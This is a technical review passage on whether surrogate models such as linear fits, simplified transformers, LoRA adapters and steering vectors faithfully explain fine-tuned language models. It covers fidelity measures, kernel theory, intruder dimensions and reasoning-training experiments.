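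In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman described what he called the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same event. With 30 candidate variables, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five of them for a linear model. Breiman pointed out that many of the resulting models usually fit almost as well as the best one, and that they give different accounts of which variables matter. Statisticians now call the models whose loss is within some small margin ε of the best the Rashomon set:

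{g : L(g) ≤ L(best) + ε}

In the simplest case, two variables are always equal in the training data. If every applicant's income equals their spending, a model that uses only income and a model that uses only spending make identical predictions. Their outputs will differ for an applicant who earns more than they spend, but nothing in the training data shows which model is in use.

According to *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025), entirely different kinds of surrogates for computer simulations can be equally accurate but rely on completely different features. Some researchers therefore measure internal fidelity, which *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) describes as the similarity between the feature attributions of the surrogate and those of the black box. An attribution scores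 how much a feature contributed to an output, and SHAP is a common way to calculate it. One version of internal fidelity, included in a review by Dembinsky and colleagues, counts how many of the k most important features the two models share. If the top three are income, debt and age for the network but income, debt and postcode for the tree, the overlap is two out of three, however high the output fidelity.

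Despite its name, internal fidelity doesn't establish mechanistic faithfulness, because two models can depend on the same inputs and process them differently. It can also be impractical to measure. SHAP needs thousands of runs to explain one case, and researchers build surrogates for simulations because the simulations are too slow to run that often. Similarly, someone who trains a same-objective surrogate to avoid full fine-tuning has no fully tuned model to check it against.

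In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested whether one language model can be used to explain another, using eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They recorded each model's log-odds on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, a measure of how strongly the model favours one answer over the other. They then removed one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how the log-odds changed. They measured agreement between two models with r², the share of the variation in one model's values explained by a linear function of the other's.

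The median r² was 0.718 for the log-odds but only 0.451 for the changes in log-odds when sentences were removed. Removing single words instead gave 0.719 and 0.168. Models often disagreed on which parts of the text mattered even when they largely agreed on the answers. Random noise doesn't explain the low agreement on sentences, since noise alone would still allow an estimated r² of at least 0.913.

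However, the contrast between answers and reasons comes partly from pooling the questions. Most models give high log-odds to true statements and low log-odds to false ones, and these two clusters raise the overall r² even if the models agree on little else. Among questions whose correct answer was "true", the r² was 0.498 for log-odds and 0.428 for the effects of removing sentences. Among those whose answer was "false", the figures were 0.407 and 0.429. When Chlenski and colleagues kept only questions that both models answered correctly, the models agreed clearly more on the effects than on the log-odds. It is safer to conclude that agreement on answers is a poor guide to agreement on reasons than that it is always higher.

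Similar internals were no better a guide. The open models distributed their attention over the text similarly (median r² of 0.904), but these attention patterns predicted almost nothing about which sentences affected the answers (0.002). One surrogate, Qwen 2.5-14B, did work well on prompts where one sentence strongly supported the answer. It identified the sentence with the most influence on GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple method based on shared words and 29% by chance. On the other prompts, it was right only 47% of the time.

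Chlenski and colleagues didn't train any of these models to copy another, so in that respect their comparison resembles a surrogate trained on the same objective as the original model more closely than a decision tree does. But the models had different pretraining, and a surrogate that starts from the same base model as the fully fine-tuned model might agree with it more.

### High fidelity without the improvement

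A surrogate can match most of a model's variation and miss the part that makes the model good. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured this with a linearity score, which is the fidelity of the best linear surrogate g to a network f:

λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

A linearity score of 1 means the linear surrogate reproduces the network exactly, and a score near 0 means it does no better than always predicting the network's average output. For each dataset, Eshbaugh trained a network, a linear surrogate fitted to the network's outputs, and a linear baseline fitted to the data. He began with an artificial curve, y = x sin(x) plus noise. The network explained 98% of the variance in y, while both linear models explained none and the linearity score was −0.01, as one would expect for such a curve.

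On the second dataset, medical insurance costs, the linear surrogate had a fidelity of 0.92 to the network but explained only 67% of the variance in the actual costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for the baseline. Eshbaugh attributes the shortfall to the network's nonlinear part, which the surrogate can't copy. But the baseline has no nonlinear part either and still scored higher, so the surrogate must also have copied some of the network's errors.

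The baseline is in effect a same-objective surrogate for the network, since it was trained on the same data without using the network's outputs. It scored better on the task than the imitation surrogate, which is also a linear model. The higher score isn't a sign of a closer match, because the imitation surrogate was fitted to match the network as closely as a linear model can on the data used to fit it.

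For the third dataset, California house prices, Eshbaugh trained the models on districts in the middle 80% of the income range and tested them on the poorest and richest tenths as well. The last column gives the surrogate's typical prediction error (root mean square) minus the network's, so a negative number means the surrogate predicted prices better.

| Test districts | Fidelity to the network | Surrogate's error minus network's |
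|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% of incomes | about 0.65 | +0.199 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | +0.128 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | −0.086 |

Fidelity was almost the same for the middle and the richest districts, but the surrogate went from much worse than the network to better. Fidelity alone would not have revealed this change. These experiments are about lost or reversed performance, and don't test whether the two models made the same prediction for different reasons.

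### Simplified transformers on unfamiliar inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) gave surrogates a more favourable test. They simplified one part of a transformer and left the rest unchanged, rather than fitting a new model to the transformer's outputs. Interpretability researchers implicitly do the same when they plot a model's activations in two or three dimensions and reason from the plot.

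They first trained small two-layer transformers on sequences of balanced brackets, such as ( [ ] { } ), with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. The task was to predict each closing bracket, which requires finding the most recent unmatched opening bracket. They scored only closing brackets at least 10 positions after their opening brackets. The transformers' accuracy was perfect on new sequences whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training, nearly perfect on new patterns, and about 75% on sequences with deeper nesting.

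The second layer's attention does the matching. It computes a "query" vector for the current position and a "key" vector for each earlier one, and attends most to positions whose keys fit the query. Friedman and colleagues simplified this step in three ways:

- Dimension reduction projected the 32-dimensional keys and queries onto the few directions that accounted for most of their variation on 1,000 training sequences.
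- Clustering replaced each key and query with the centre of the nearest cluster, again using training sequences.
- One-hot attention put all of the attention on the single best-fitting position, and used no data.

With only four dimensions, the simplified model matched the original's predictions on nearly 100% of familiar patterns. It deviated considerably on unfamiliar patterns, which the original handled almost perfectly. Clustering produced the same kind of gap. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified model failed on some brackets at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right.

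The errors help explain why. One of the strongest signals in the keys and queries is whether the nesting depth is odd or even. The simplified models kept this signal but represented the exact depth less precisely, and they tended to attend to a bracket an even number of positions from the right one. On the shorter, familiar sequences, the odd-or-even signal was usually enough to find the match. So a feature can account for little of the variation in training data and still be essential on harder inputs.

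The version with one-hot attention matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. At these depths, the original sometimes gave the right bracket the most attention but also spread some over other brackets, which one-hot attention prevented. Studying this version would have led a researcher to overestimate how well the original model generalises, whereas the reduced or clustered versions would have led them to underestimate it.

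Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with four-layer transformers that predicted the next character of computer code. They trained the models on Java functions and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go, simplifying one attention head at a time by reducing its dimensions. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on the new languages. The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the function. With one head reduced to 16 dimensions, agreement on these words was 75% for Java and as low as 61% for other languages. This head seems to copy earlier words, which requires it to attend to exactly the right place. The gaps were smaller for spaces and keywords, which the model can predict from nearby text.

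Some kinds of unfamiliar input produced no gap. Agreement was no lower on Java functions with deeper nesting than on ordinary ones, perhaps because real code contains other clues to which bracket comes next. A third task, translating simple instructions into commands, showed no gap when a familiar verb appeared in new combinations and a small gap when the sequences were longer than in training. All of these models were tiny by current standards, so the gaps may differ in size in large language models. Simplifying several parts at once, as a surrogate for a whole fine-tuning run effectively does, could make them larger.

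### Surrogates that never see the tuned model

Most of these surrogates learned directly from the model they explain, an advantage that a same-objective surrogate lacks. LIME and the loan tree are fitted to the black box's outputs, and the transcoder adapters of Hu and colleagues learn from the tuned model. A same-objective surrogate agrees with full fine-tuning only indirectly, because both learn to give answers that score well. If one model is right on a fraction a of the questions and another on a fraction b, they must agree on at least a + b − 1 of them. Two models with 90% accuracy must therefore agree on at least 80% of the questions, but with 60% accuracy the minimum falls to 20%. This guarantee doesn't cover the models' reasons or their answers to unfamiliar questions.

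The Rashomon effect is also a greater problem for a same-objective surrogate, which can end up near any member of the Rashomon set that its restricted form can reach. An imitation surrogate is trained to match one particular member, the model that full fine-tuning produced.

A decision tree shares no internal parts with a neural network, so researchers can compare the two only through their inputs and outputs. Training a steering vector starts from the same base weights as full fine-tuning, so researchers can use cross-intervention, which is like Sullivan's elimination test but applied to the model's internals.

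Two models that share weights don't necessarily agree. The simplified transformers of Friedman and colleagues kept nearly all of the original model's weights and still diverged from it. But shared weights may limit how much the results of restricted and full fine-tuning can differ, particularly if full fine-tuning moves the weights only a short distance from their shared starting point.

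## When does theory predict that a restricted and a full update agree, and do measured weights bear it out?

If training moves the weights only a short distance, we can treat the model's outputs as linear functions of the weight changes. A calculation at the starting weights can then predict what restricted and full fine-tuning will each learn and when the two will agree.

### The small-change case

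Let f(x) be one output of the model for an input x, such as the log-odds of one answer over another. The gradient ∇f(x) lists how quickly that output changes with each weight. If training changes the weights by a small amount δ, then

f_tuned(x) ≈ f_base(x) + ∇f(x)·δ

One step of gradient descent on a training input x′ changes the weights by δ = −ηχ∇f(x′). Here η is the learning rate, and χ is the rate at which the loss rises with the output for x′. Substituting this into the first formula gives the effect of the step on any other input x:

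change in f(x) ≈ −ηχ K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

K, the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a training step on one input changes the model's output on another. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) sets two conditions for the kernel to describe a whole training run. The linear formula has to stay accurate, and the gradients have to stay close to their values before training.

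A restricted surrogate has a shorter list of trainable numbers, z, which change the weights by δ = Sz for some fixed matrix S. A gradient step on z changes the weights by −ηχSSᵀ∇f(x′), so the surrogate's kernel is

K_P(x, x′) = ∇f(x)ᵀP∇f(x′), where P = SSᵀ

For example, if the surrogate trains some weights and freezes the rest, P keeps the gradient entries for the trained weights and sets the others to zero.

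The two methods learn the same function if K_P is a constant multiple of K, both for every pair of training inputs and for every pairing of a test input with a training input. The constant affects only the speed of training, and a different learning rate can make up for it. Both kinds of pair matter, as one can see from the result of training to zero squared error:

f_tuned(x) = f_base(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − f_base(X))

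X stands for the training inputs and Y for their targets. The kernel values K(X, X) determine how training fits the data, and K(x, X) determines how that fit carries over to a new input x. A surrogate whose kernel matched that of full fine-tuning only on the training inputs would have the same training loss at every step but could still answer new questions differently.

Even proportional kernels guarantee only that the outputs agree, because full fine-tuning moves the weights along ∇f(x′) and the surrogate moves them along P∇f(x′).

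The condition on P is exact only for plain gradient descent, whereas most developers train language models with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately. Malladi and colleagues show that early in training Adam's step depends roughly on the sign of each gradient entry, which gives the kernel ∇f(x)·sign(∇f(x′)). Under this approximation, a surrogate moves the weights by a multiple of S sign(Sᵀ∇f(x′)), and in general no fixed P turns the full step into this one.

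### The first steps of a LoRA adapter

Developers usually start a LoRA adapter BA with B at zero and A at random values, so that it has no effect on the weight matrix W before training. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W, so that a full step would be −ηG. By the chain rule, the gradient for B is GAᵀ and the gradient for A is BᵀG. Since B is zero, A's gradient is zero too, and only B moves. It becomes −ηGAᵀ, and the weight matrix therefore moves by

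BA = −ηG AᵀA

This is the full step multiplied by AᵀA in place of P. Many implementations also scale BA by α/r, where r is the rank, and this multiplies the step by (α/r)², as in the formula in *LoRA-GA²* (2026).

A starts to move later, but slowly. After a few steps B is of order η, so A's gradient is also of order η, A moves by order η², and this changes BA by order η³. A lemma in *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA* (2026) gives the same order for the error from treating A as frozen. Over a long run, B may not stay small. *AltLoRA* (2025) drops terms in η² and derives the general step in BA as −η(G AᵀA + BBᵀG), omitting the scaling factor. The second term grows with B.

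The closer AᵀA is to the identity matrix, the closer LoRA's first step is to a full step. If the entries of A are independent and normally distributed with variance 1/r, AᵀA equals the identity on average at any rank, but training uses only one random draw of A. For two unit-length inputs x and x′ to the weight matrix, the full kernel contains the factor x·x′, and Malladi and colleagues prove that LoRA's kernel contains xᵀAᵀAx′ in its place. The difference between these two factors has a standard deviation of √((1 + (x·x′)²)/r). The table shows this standard deviation when x·x′ is 0.5.

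| Rank | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 |
| 8 | 0.40 |
| 64 | 0.14 |
| 1,024 | 0.03 |

At rank 1, the matrix A is a single row aᵀ with a random direction, the first step is −η(Ga)aᵀ, and the typical error is more than twice the correct value. *LoRA Provides Differential Privacy by Design via Random Sketching* (2024) describes a LoRA step as the full gradient G plus a noise term, G(AᵀA − I). As long as A barely changes, AᵀA − I stays nearly the same at every step, so longer training doesn't average this noise away.

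Malladi and colleagues also prove that LoRA preserves the full kernel with high probability if the rank is large enough. With gradients and inputs scaled to a length of at most 1, a rank of 20 log(N)/ε² keeps every kernel entry for N training examples within ε of its value under full fine-tuning. For 32 examples and an error of 0.1, the formula gives a rank of about 6,900, but the vectors in the model they tested, RoBERTa-base, have only 768 dimensions. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for the adapters people train. It does not show that such a high rank is necessary, however, and LoRA and full fine-tuning reached similar accuracies in practice. With 64 examples per class, LoRA scored 90.0% and full fine-tuning 89.7% on SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, LoRA scored 73.8% and full fine-tuning 72.8%.

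### A worked example

Consider a single layer that multiplies its input by a matrix. The training data consists of one input x and a target t, the vector that fine-tuning should add to the layer's output for x.

Suppose the only training example has input x and is fit perfectly by adding t to a layer's output. A steering vector converges to t and adds it for every input. Full fine-tuning, starting from zero change, converges to the matrix t xᵀ/‖x‖², because each gradient step is a multiple of t xᵀ. Both methods fit the training example perfectly, but for another input x′ of the same length, the matrix adds t multiplied by the cosine between x and x′. An input with a cosine of 0.1, for example, receives only 0.1t.

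The steering vector's kernel is 1 for every pair of inputs x and x′, and the full update's kernel is x·x′. The two kernels are proportional only if x·x′ is the same for all pairs, which is nearly true when the inputs share a large common component. Such a component may be one reason full fine-tuning moved different inputs in similar directions in Gröger and colleagues' experiments.

After training on x, a rank-1 adapter b aᵀ adds t(a·x′)/(a·x) to the output for x′. If a has kept its random starting value and x′ is at right angles to x, this is t times the ratio of two unrelated random numbers. In half of all random starts, the adapter would change the output for x′ by more than it changes the output for x, whereas full fine-tuning wouldn't change the output for x′ at all. Training normally moves a too, always along x. If a starts small, it ends up nearly parallel to x, and the adapter nearly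 agrees with the full update. Agreement therefore depends on the starting values as well as the rank.

If we add a second training input, x₂, with a target of zero, the steering vector can't fit both examples, and under squared error it settles at 0.5t. Full fine-tuning can fit both exactly as long as neither input is a multiple of the other. So can a rank-1 adapter, with b = t and a chosen so that a·x = 1 and a·x₂ = 0. If the two inputs have length 1 and cosine c, the shortest a that does this has length 1/√(1 − c²). This is 1 when the inputs are at right angles and 2.3 when c is 0.9, so treating similar inputs differently takes a larger update, for which the small-change approximation is less reliable.

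The second example makes the steering vector's limitation visible in the training loss. Without such an example, both methods have the same loss and differ only on new inputs. The contrast is weaker in a deep network, where later layers can turn the same vector into different effects.

### How nearly linear is real fine-tuning?

Malladi and colleagues tested the kernel account on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. They first used the kernel in place of fine-tuning, and on 12 tasks it consistently came close to the fine-tuned model's performance. They then checked the training runs and found that 8 tasks met their criteria for kernel behaviour. The criterion for linearity was lenient, since the linear formula had to recover only half or more of the improvement from fine-tuning, and nearly half the improvement on a passing task could have come from nonlinear effects.

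The wording of the task made a large difference. The theory predicts kernel behaviour when a prompt turns the task into one the base model can almost do, such as filling the blank in "This is ___" with "great" or "terrible". For classifying types of question, the prompt was only a colon, and with 64 examples per class the kernel scored 77.8%, compared with 93.2% for fine-tuning. The theory is therefore most credible when fine-tuning brings out an ability the base model nearly has.

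Developers can encourage linearity by penalising distance from the base weights. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) added a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss. They proved a limit on how far the tuned model's outputs can differ from a linearised model's. The proof assumes squared error and plain gradient descent, and the limit loosens as training continues. They then trained rank-8 LoRA adapters in RoBERTa-base with varying penalties. In CoLA, the first task in the table, the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical.

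| Task | λ | Distance moved by weights | Difference from linearised outputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 0 | 0.960 | 1.47 | 79.7% |
| CoLA | 10 | 0.350 | 1.12 | 79.6% |
| SST-2 | 0 | 2.519 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| SST-2 | 0.5 | 0.700 | 3.33 | 93.0% |
| SST-2 | 10 | 0.336 | 2.30 | 91.2% |

On CoLA, the strong penalty reduced how far the weights moved from their starting values by 64%, but it reduced the difference in outputs by only 24%. On SST-2, a weak penalty kept the weights much closer to their starting values but increased the difference in outputs. A small change in weights is therefore only a rough guide to whether the linear theory applies. Accuracy hardly changed, so training could find equally good solutions close to the base model.

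Both experiments used a model of about 125 million parameters and short classification tasks. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) reports a check of near-linear training on the much larger LLaMA-3-8B. That check is still far from showing that a long training run on open-ended answers stays in the linear regime.

### When steering matches a weight update

*Why Steering Works* (2026) describes the methods in a common form, as changes to a layer that computes Wx + b. Steering changes only the bias b, which is the same for every input. A fixed steering vector can therefore match the effect of a weight change ΔW only to the extent that ΔW x is the same for all relevant inputs.

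The equivalence in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* is broader because it lets the added vector depend on the activations. It concerns the gated feed-forward block of recent models, whose output for an activation vector h is

y = W_d m, where m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)

W_g, W_u and W_d are weight matrices, φ is a fixed nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Small weight changes shift the output by approximately

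Δy ≈ ΔW_d m + W_d Δm

where Δm comes from the changes to W_g and W_u. Steering before the block can affect y only through Δm, so it may be unable to reproduce the term ΔW_d m. As Adila and Cooper, in *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, point out, any part of that term outside the directions W_d can produce is out of reach.

Steering after the feed-forward block can reproduce any change to that block's output, but it leaves out changes that arrive from attention by the residual stream. In a small Llama model, the feed-forward output was only 40 to 70% as large as the output of the whole layer. Steering at the end of the layer covers both. In principle it can then match full fine-tuning exactly, by adding

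δh = h_full − h_base

This holds for any fine-tuned model, because it amounts to replacing the base model's activations with the tuned model's. It is informative only when δh must be a simple function of h.

The experiments used a rank-8 linear adapter at the end of every layer, with about 0.04% as many trainable parameters as the model has weights. When trained on the same objective as full fine-tuning, these adapters came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of its average accuracy over six datasets, for each of four models. The conference abstract of *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* gives the range as 0.4 to 1.5. Simpler adapters fell further behind. The next table shows the simpler adapters' average accuracy minus that of full fine-tuning, in percentage points.

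| Model | Rank-1 adapter | One vector per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.8 | −2.6 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −1.5 | −4.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B | −2.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.9 | −1.7 |

The averages conceal some large gaps. On ListOps, where the task is to evaluate nested operations on lists of digits, full fine-tuning of Qwen 3 4B reached 77.1%. The rank-8 adapter reached 74.0%, the fixed vectors 65.3% and the rank-1 adapter 63.6%. Letting the change depend on the input, as the worked example requires, was evidently not enough with only one direction per layer, since the rank-1 adapter does this and did no better than the fixed vectors.

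Adila and Cooper also examined the shifts h_full − h_base from fully tuned models and found that they lay close to a low-dimensional subspace. They then fitted the best linear map from the base model's activations to these shifts. The model steered with this map had output probabilities about as far from the tuned model's as those of ReFT, an existing steering method, and often slightly farther. A linear change can be enough for the score even though the change made by full fine-tuning isn't linear.

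Some evidence suggests that both kinds of update begin in the same direction. When *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* trained a steering adapter and weight changes together in one model, the 50 leading directions of their first updates nearly coincided at the three layers examined, because both follow the same errors on the training data. They can still do different things as training continues. A layer's output is a sum x + F(x), where F is the feed-forward block, and a weight change in F can double F(x) while leaving x alone. A linear steering adapter acts on the sum, so it can't separate x from F(x) if they lie along the same direction.

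### Being able to express an update, and learning it

In *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, Zeng and Lee (2023) study what LoRA could represent with the best possible adapters. They begin with a network of L linear layers, which is equivalent to a single matrix. Let E be the difference between the target matrix and the frozen network's matrix. Under mild conditions, adapters of rank R on every layer can reduce the error to σ_{RL+1}(E), the size of the largest component of E that remains after the RL largest are removed. Low-rank changes in successive layers therefore add up, so rank-1 adapters on 32 layers can together make a rank-32 correction.

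For fully connected networks with nonlinear layers, Zeng and Lee prove that LoRA can reproduce a smaller target network exactly if

rank ≥ width of frozen network × (depth of target / depth of frozen network)

The proof also allows changes to the biases. When the target is as deep as the frozen network, the required rank equals the full width, so the adapter is no longer restricted. For transformers of equal size, a rank of half the embedding dimension is enough, or 2,048 for an embedding of 4,096 dimensions. These thresholds cover almost any target, however different from the frozen network. A fine-tuned model is much closer to its base, so far lower ranks might be enough.

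Zeng and Lee prove that suitable adapters exist by constructing them from the target's weights. A surrogate trained on the same objective doesn't have those weights. Gradient descent finds some adapter with a low loss, and which one depends on the starting values, the learning rate and the data. Zeng and Lee therefore exclude optimisation and generalisation from their results.

In the worked example, a rank-1 adapter can express the full update without learning it. The adapter equals the full update t xᵀ/‖x‖² exactly when b = t/‖x‖² and a = x. But the gradient for a is always a multiple of x, so training never changes the part of a that is at right angles to x. That part keeps its random initial values, which affect how the finished adapter responds to new inputs. Results about what a surrogate can't express are firmer because they hold however it is trained. For instance, no constant vector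 can fit both examples.

### New directions in the weights

The algebra of the first step suggests how the weights should differ. Full fine-tuning can spread its change over many directions, while LoRA has to concentrate its change in r of them. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked for this difference with the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts, W = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. The uᵢ are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and so are the vᵢ. The singular value σᵢ gives the size of each part, so the parts with the largest values have the most effect on what the matrix does.

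They call a singular vector of the tuned matrix an intruder dimension if its cosine with every singular vector of the original matrix is below a threshold ε. This may sound impossible, since the original vectors cover the whole space. But in 4,096 dimensions a vector spread evenly over all of them has a cosine of only 0.016 with each. The algorithm for counting intruders is:

1. Decompose the original and the tuned versions of a weight matrix.
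2. Take the singular vectors of the tuned matrix with the largest singular values, usually the top ten.
3. Compare each with all of the original singular vectors.
4. Count those whose cosines are all below ε, and add up the counts over the model's matrices.

Shuttleworth and colleagues applied it to RoBERTa-base trained on six classification tasks, LLaMA2-7B trained on code or mathematics, and LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions. Full fine-tuning produced almost no intruders, even with ε as high as 0.6 to 0.9. LoRA consistently produced them in RoBERTa at ranks up to 16, and in LLaMA2-7B at ranks up to at least 256. At rank 2,048, the LLaMA2-7B mathematics model had none and closely resembled the fully tuned one. This fits the theory's prediction that LoRA approaches full fine-tuning as its rank rises.

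The results above used a scaling factor of α = 2r. When α was fixed at 8 instead, intruders appeared at every rank, including very high ones, although accuracy on the task was equivalent. Higher learning rates also produced more intruders. Changing the random seed for the adapter's starting values didn't change the resulting structure, so these directions aren't accidents of one run.

To find out what the intruders do, Shuttleworth and colleagues scaled down the largest one in each tuned matrix:

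W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

A λ of 1 leaves the model unchanged, and a λ of 0 removes the intruder. Forgetting here means the increase in a model's loss on text like its pretraining data. In a LLaMA2-7B model fine-tuned on mathematics with rank-256 LoRA, a λ of 0.3 lowered test accuracy by 0.1% and undid 33.3% of the forgetting. In a RoBERTa model trained to recognise duplicate questions, a λ of 0.7 left accuracy unchanged and undid 33.2% of the forgetting. Scaling down an original singular vector of similar size instead made forgetting worse.

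These results matter for interpreting adapters because the most prominent new direction in a tuned matrix may contribute little to the task and much to side effects that full fine-tuning produces in another way, if at all. In these experiments, full fine-tuning usually forgot more than LoRA despite having almost no intruder dimensions, so something else must have caused its forgetting.

### What decides whether an intruder appears

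Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, derived a threshold for each layer from its original singular values. Let θ̄ be the strength at which a new direction, placed at random relative to the original ones, should stand out. An adapter with scaling factor γ should then produce an intruder when someone multiplies it by more than

s* = θ̄ / (γσ₁(BA))

where σ₁(BA) is the largest singular value of the adapter's product. If s* is below 1, the adapter should already have an intruder as trained. Across 18 adapters, the prediction was within a factor of two of the measured threshold on 82% of layers. Assigning every layer its adapter's median measured threshold did equally well by this test, at 83%, but that requires measuring the thresholds first and can't rank the layers.

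With rank-256 adapters, the share of layers with intruders varied greatly by base model, from 0% in OLMo-2 to 8 to 17% in Qwen and Llama and 91% in Mistral. To compare adapters with full fine-tuning, Xie and Alanwar trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both ways on the same data for the same number of steps. The full updates spread their energy over about 385 and 345 directions, respectively, counting stronger directions more heavily. The largest new component in these full updates was typically less than 1% of the threshold.

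Xie and Alanwar also built artificial updates of equal total size. Updates concentrated in one random direction produced intruders in every layer tested, while updates concentrated along the matrix's own leading directions produced none. When they spread the update over 16 random directions, it had to be three times as strong to produce intruders. A low-rank update therefore produces an intruder only if it is also strong and points in a new direction.

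A surrogate's training settings can change its structure without much effect on its score. Halving the learning rate of the Mistral adapter reduced the share of layers with intruders from 91% to 27%, while accuracy on school mathematics rose from 64.6% to 68.8%. Someone who interpreted only the first adapter could have mistaken an effect of the learning rate for a requirement of the task.

### The rank of full updates

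*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics, using about 100,000 instruction examples or about 20 billion tokens of continued pretraining. At the usual ranks, LoRA did substantially worse on the new material but kept more of the base model's other abilities. The rank of full fine-tuning's weight changes, measured as the number of directions needed to account for 90% of their variance, was 10 to 100 times that of a typical adapter. According to the account of this study in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, rank 256 closed the performance gap in instruction tuning but not in continued pretraining.

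So a low-rank surrogate can't copy the full change to the weights, but it might still copy the part that matters for a given behaviour, which may not depend on every direction of the change. Each training token contributes a rank-1 gradient to a weight matrix, and the sum over many varied tokens can have a high rank even if a few directions produce most of the behaviour. Adam can raise the rank further by rescaling each weight separately. Researchers can look for the rank above which a behaviour stops changing, as some have done for emergent misalignment.

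The accuracy gap between the methods may also depend less on rank than it seems to. In the prompt-safety experiments of *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, full fine-tuning led rank-16 LoRA by 2 to 3 percentage points at conventional learning rates when the two models trained on labels alone. In the one model where the same search chose both learning rates, the gap closed. The kernel argument gives a reason to expect this, since a restriction changes the size of each step as well as its direction, so a learning rate that suits one method may not suit the other.

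## Do small surrogates recover what reasoning training does?

Reasoning training teaches a language model to write out its working, often at length, before it gives an answer. The two main methods are reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the answers, and distillation, in which the model learns to reproduce working written by a stronger reasoning model. Researchers have trained small surrogates with both methods, and many score nearly as well as fully fine-tuned models on mathematics tests.

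### One vector per layer

Sinii and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with training one steering vector per layer on four open models. They trained both with reinforcement learning on either GSM8K or MATH, a harder collection of problems. The model earned a reward only if it put the correct answer in a box. The table gives accuracy on 500 test problems from the collection used for training, and recovery fractions calculated from those scores.

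| Model | Problems | Base | Full fine-tuning | Vectors | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6% | 78.9% | 73.8% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3% | 86.5% | 79.9% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.1% | 76.5% | 70.4% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 1.5% | 44.5% | 51.4% | 116% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 28.7% | 70.4% | 65.3% | 88% |
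| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 0.8% | 27.4% | 22.1% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH | 32.5% | 52.4% | 50.8% | 92% |

Two of the base models started at about 1%, probably in part because they rarely boxed their answers. Some of their gain would then come from learning the answer format, which a constant vector can easily supply. The recovery fraction does not distinguish this gain from better mathematics.

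The two methods also gave different results on the collection the models hadn't trained on. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on GSM8K, the vectors scored 6 points below full fine-tuning on GSM8K but 6 points above it on MATH. Sinii and colleagues attribute the vectors' higher scores to the regularising effect of training so few numbers. If they are right, the restriction changed what the model learned as well as making it easier to interpret. A rank-4 LoRA, which can change the model's activations differently at each token, was never more than about 3 points below full fine-tuning.

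Sinii and colleagues interpreted the vectors with the logit lens, which compares a vector with the output direction for each token in the vocabulary. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on GSM8K, the vector at layer 2 was closest to programming terms and proper names. At layer 17 the closest words were about correctness, and at layer 30 they included connectives such as "because" and "therefore". A language model grouped the words and named the groups. The logit lens doesn't account for how later layers transform the vector. Sinii and colleagues only scored the fully tuned models on test problems, so we don't know whether full fine-tuning promotes the same words.

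### What a single vector does

Vectors at many layers can interact, which makes any one of them hard to explain. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) therefore trained one vector at a time in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They averaged accuracy over six sets of mathematics problems. Qwen scored 14.3% before training, 43.8% after full reinforcement learning and 42.9% with a vector at every layer. A single vector at the last layer reached 29.4%, just over half of the full gain. Most single vectors at earlier layers did better, and the best reached 40.1%.

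These percentages depend heavily on the baseline. All the scores above come from sampling, in which the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. If the untrained Qwen model always picks its most probable token, it scores 24.8%. This change alone closes 36% of the gap to full fine-tuning, and in Llama it closes 67%. A good part of the recovery may therefore come from less random token choices, which many different updates could produce.

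No later layer processes the last-layer vector, so it directly raises the probability of the tokens it points towards. In Qwen, the closest token was "To", and its probability rose mainly at the first token of the answer. Sinii and colleagues added "To" to the end of each prompt and ran the base model without any vector. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about 75% of the vector's gain. An answer that begins with "To" probably continues with something like "solve this problem", after which the base model works through the steps.

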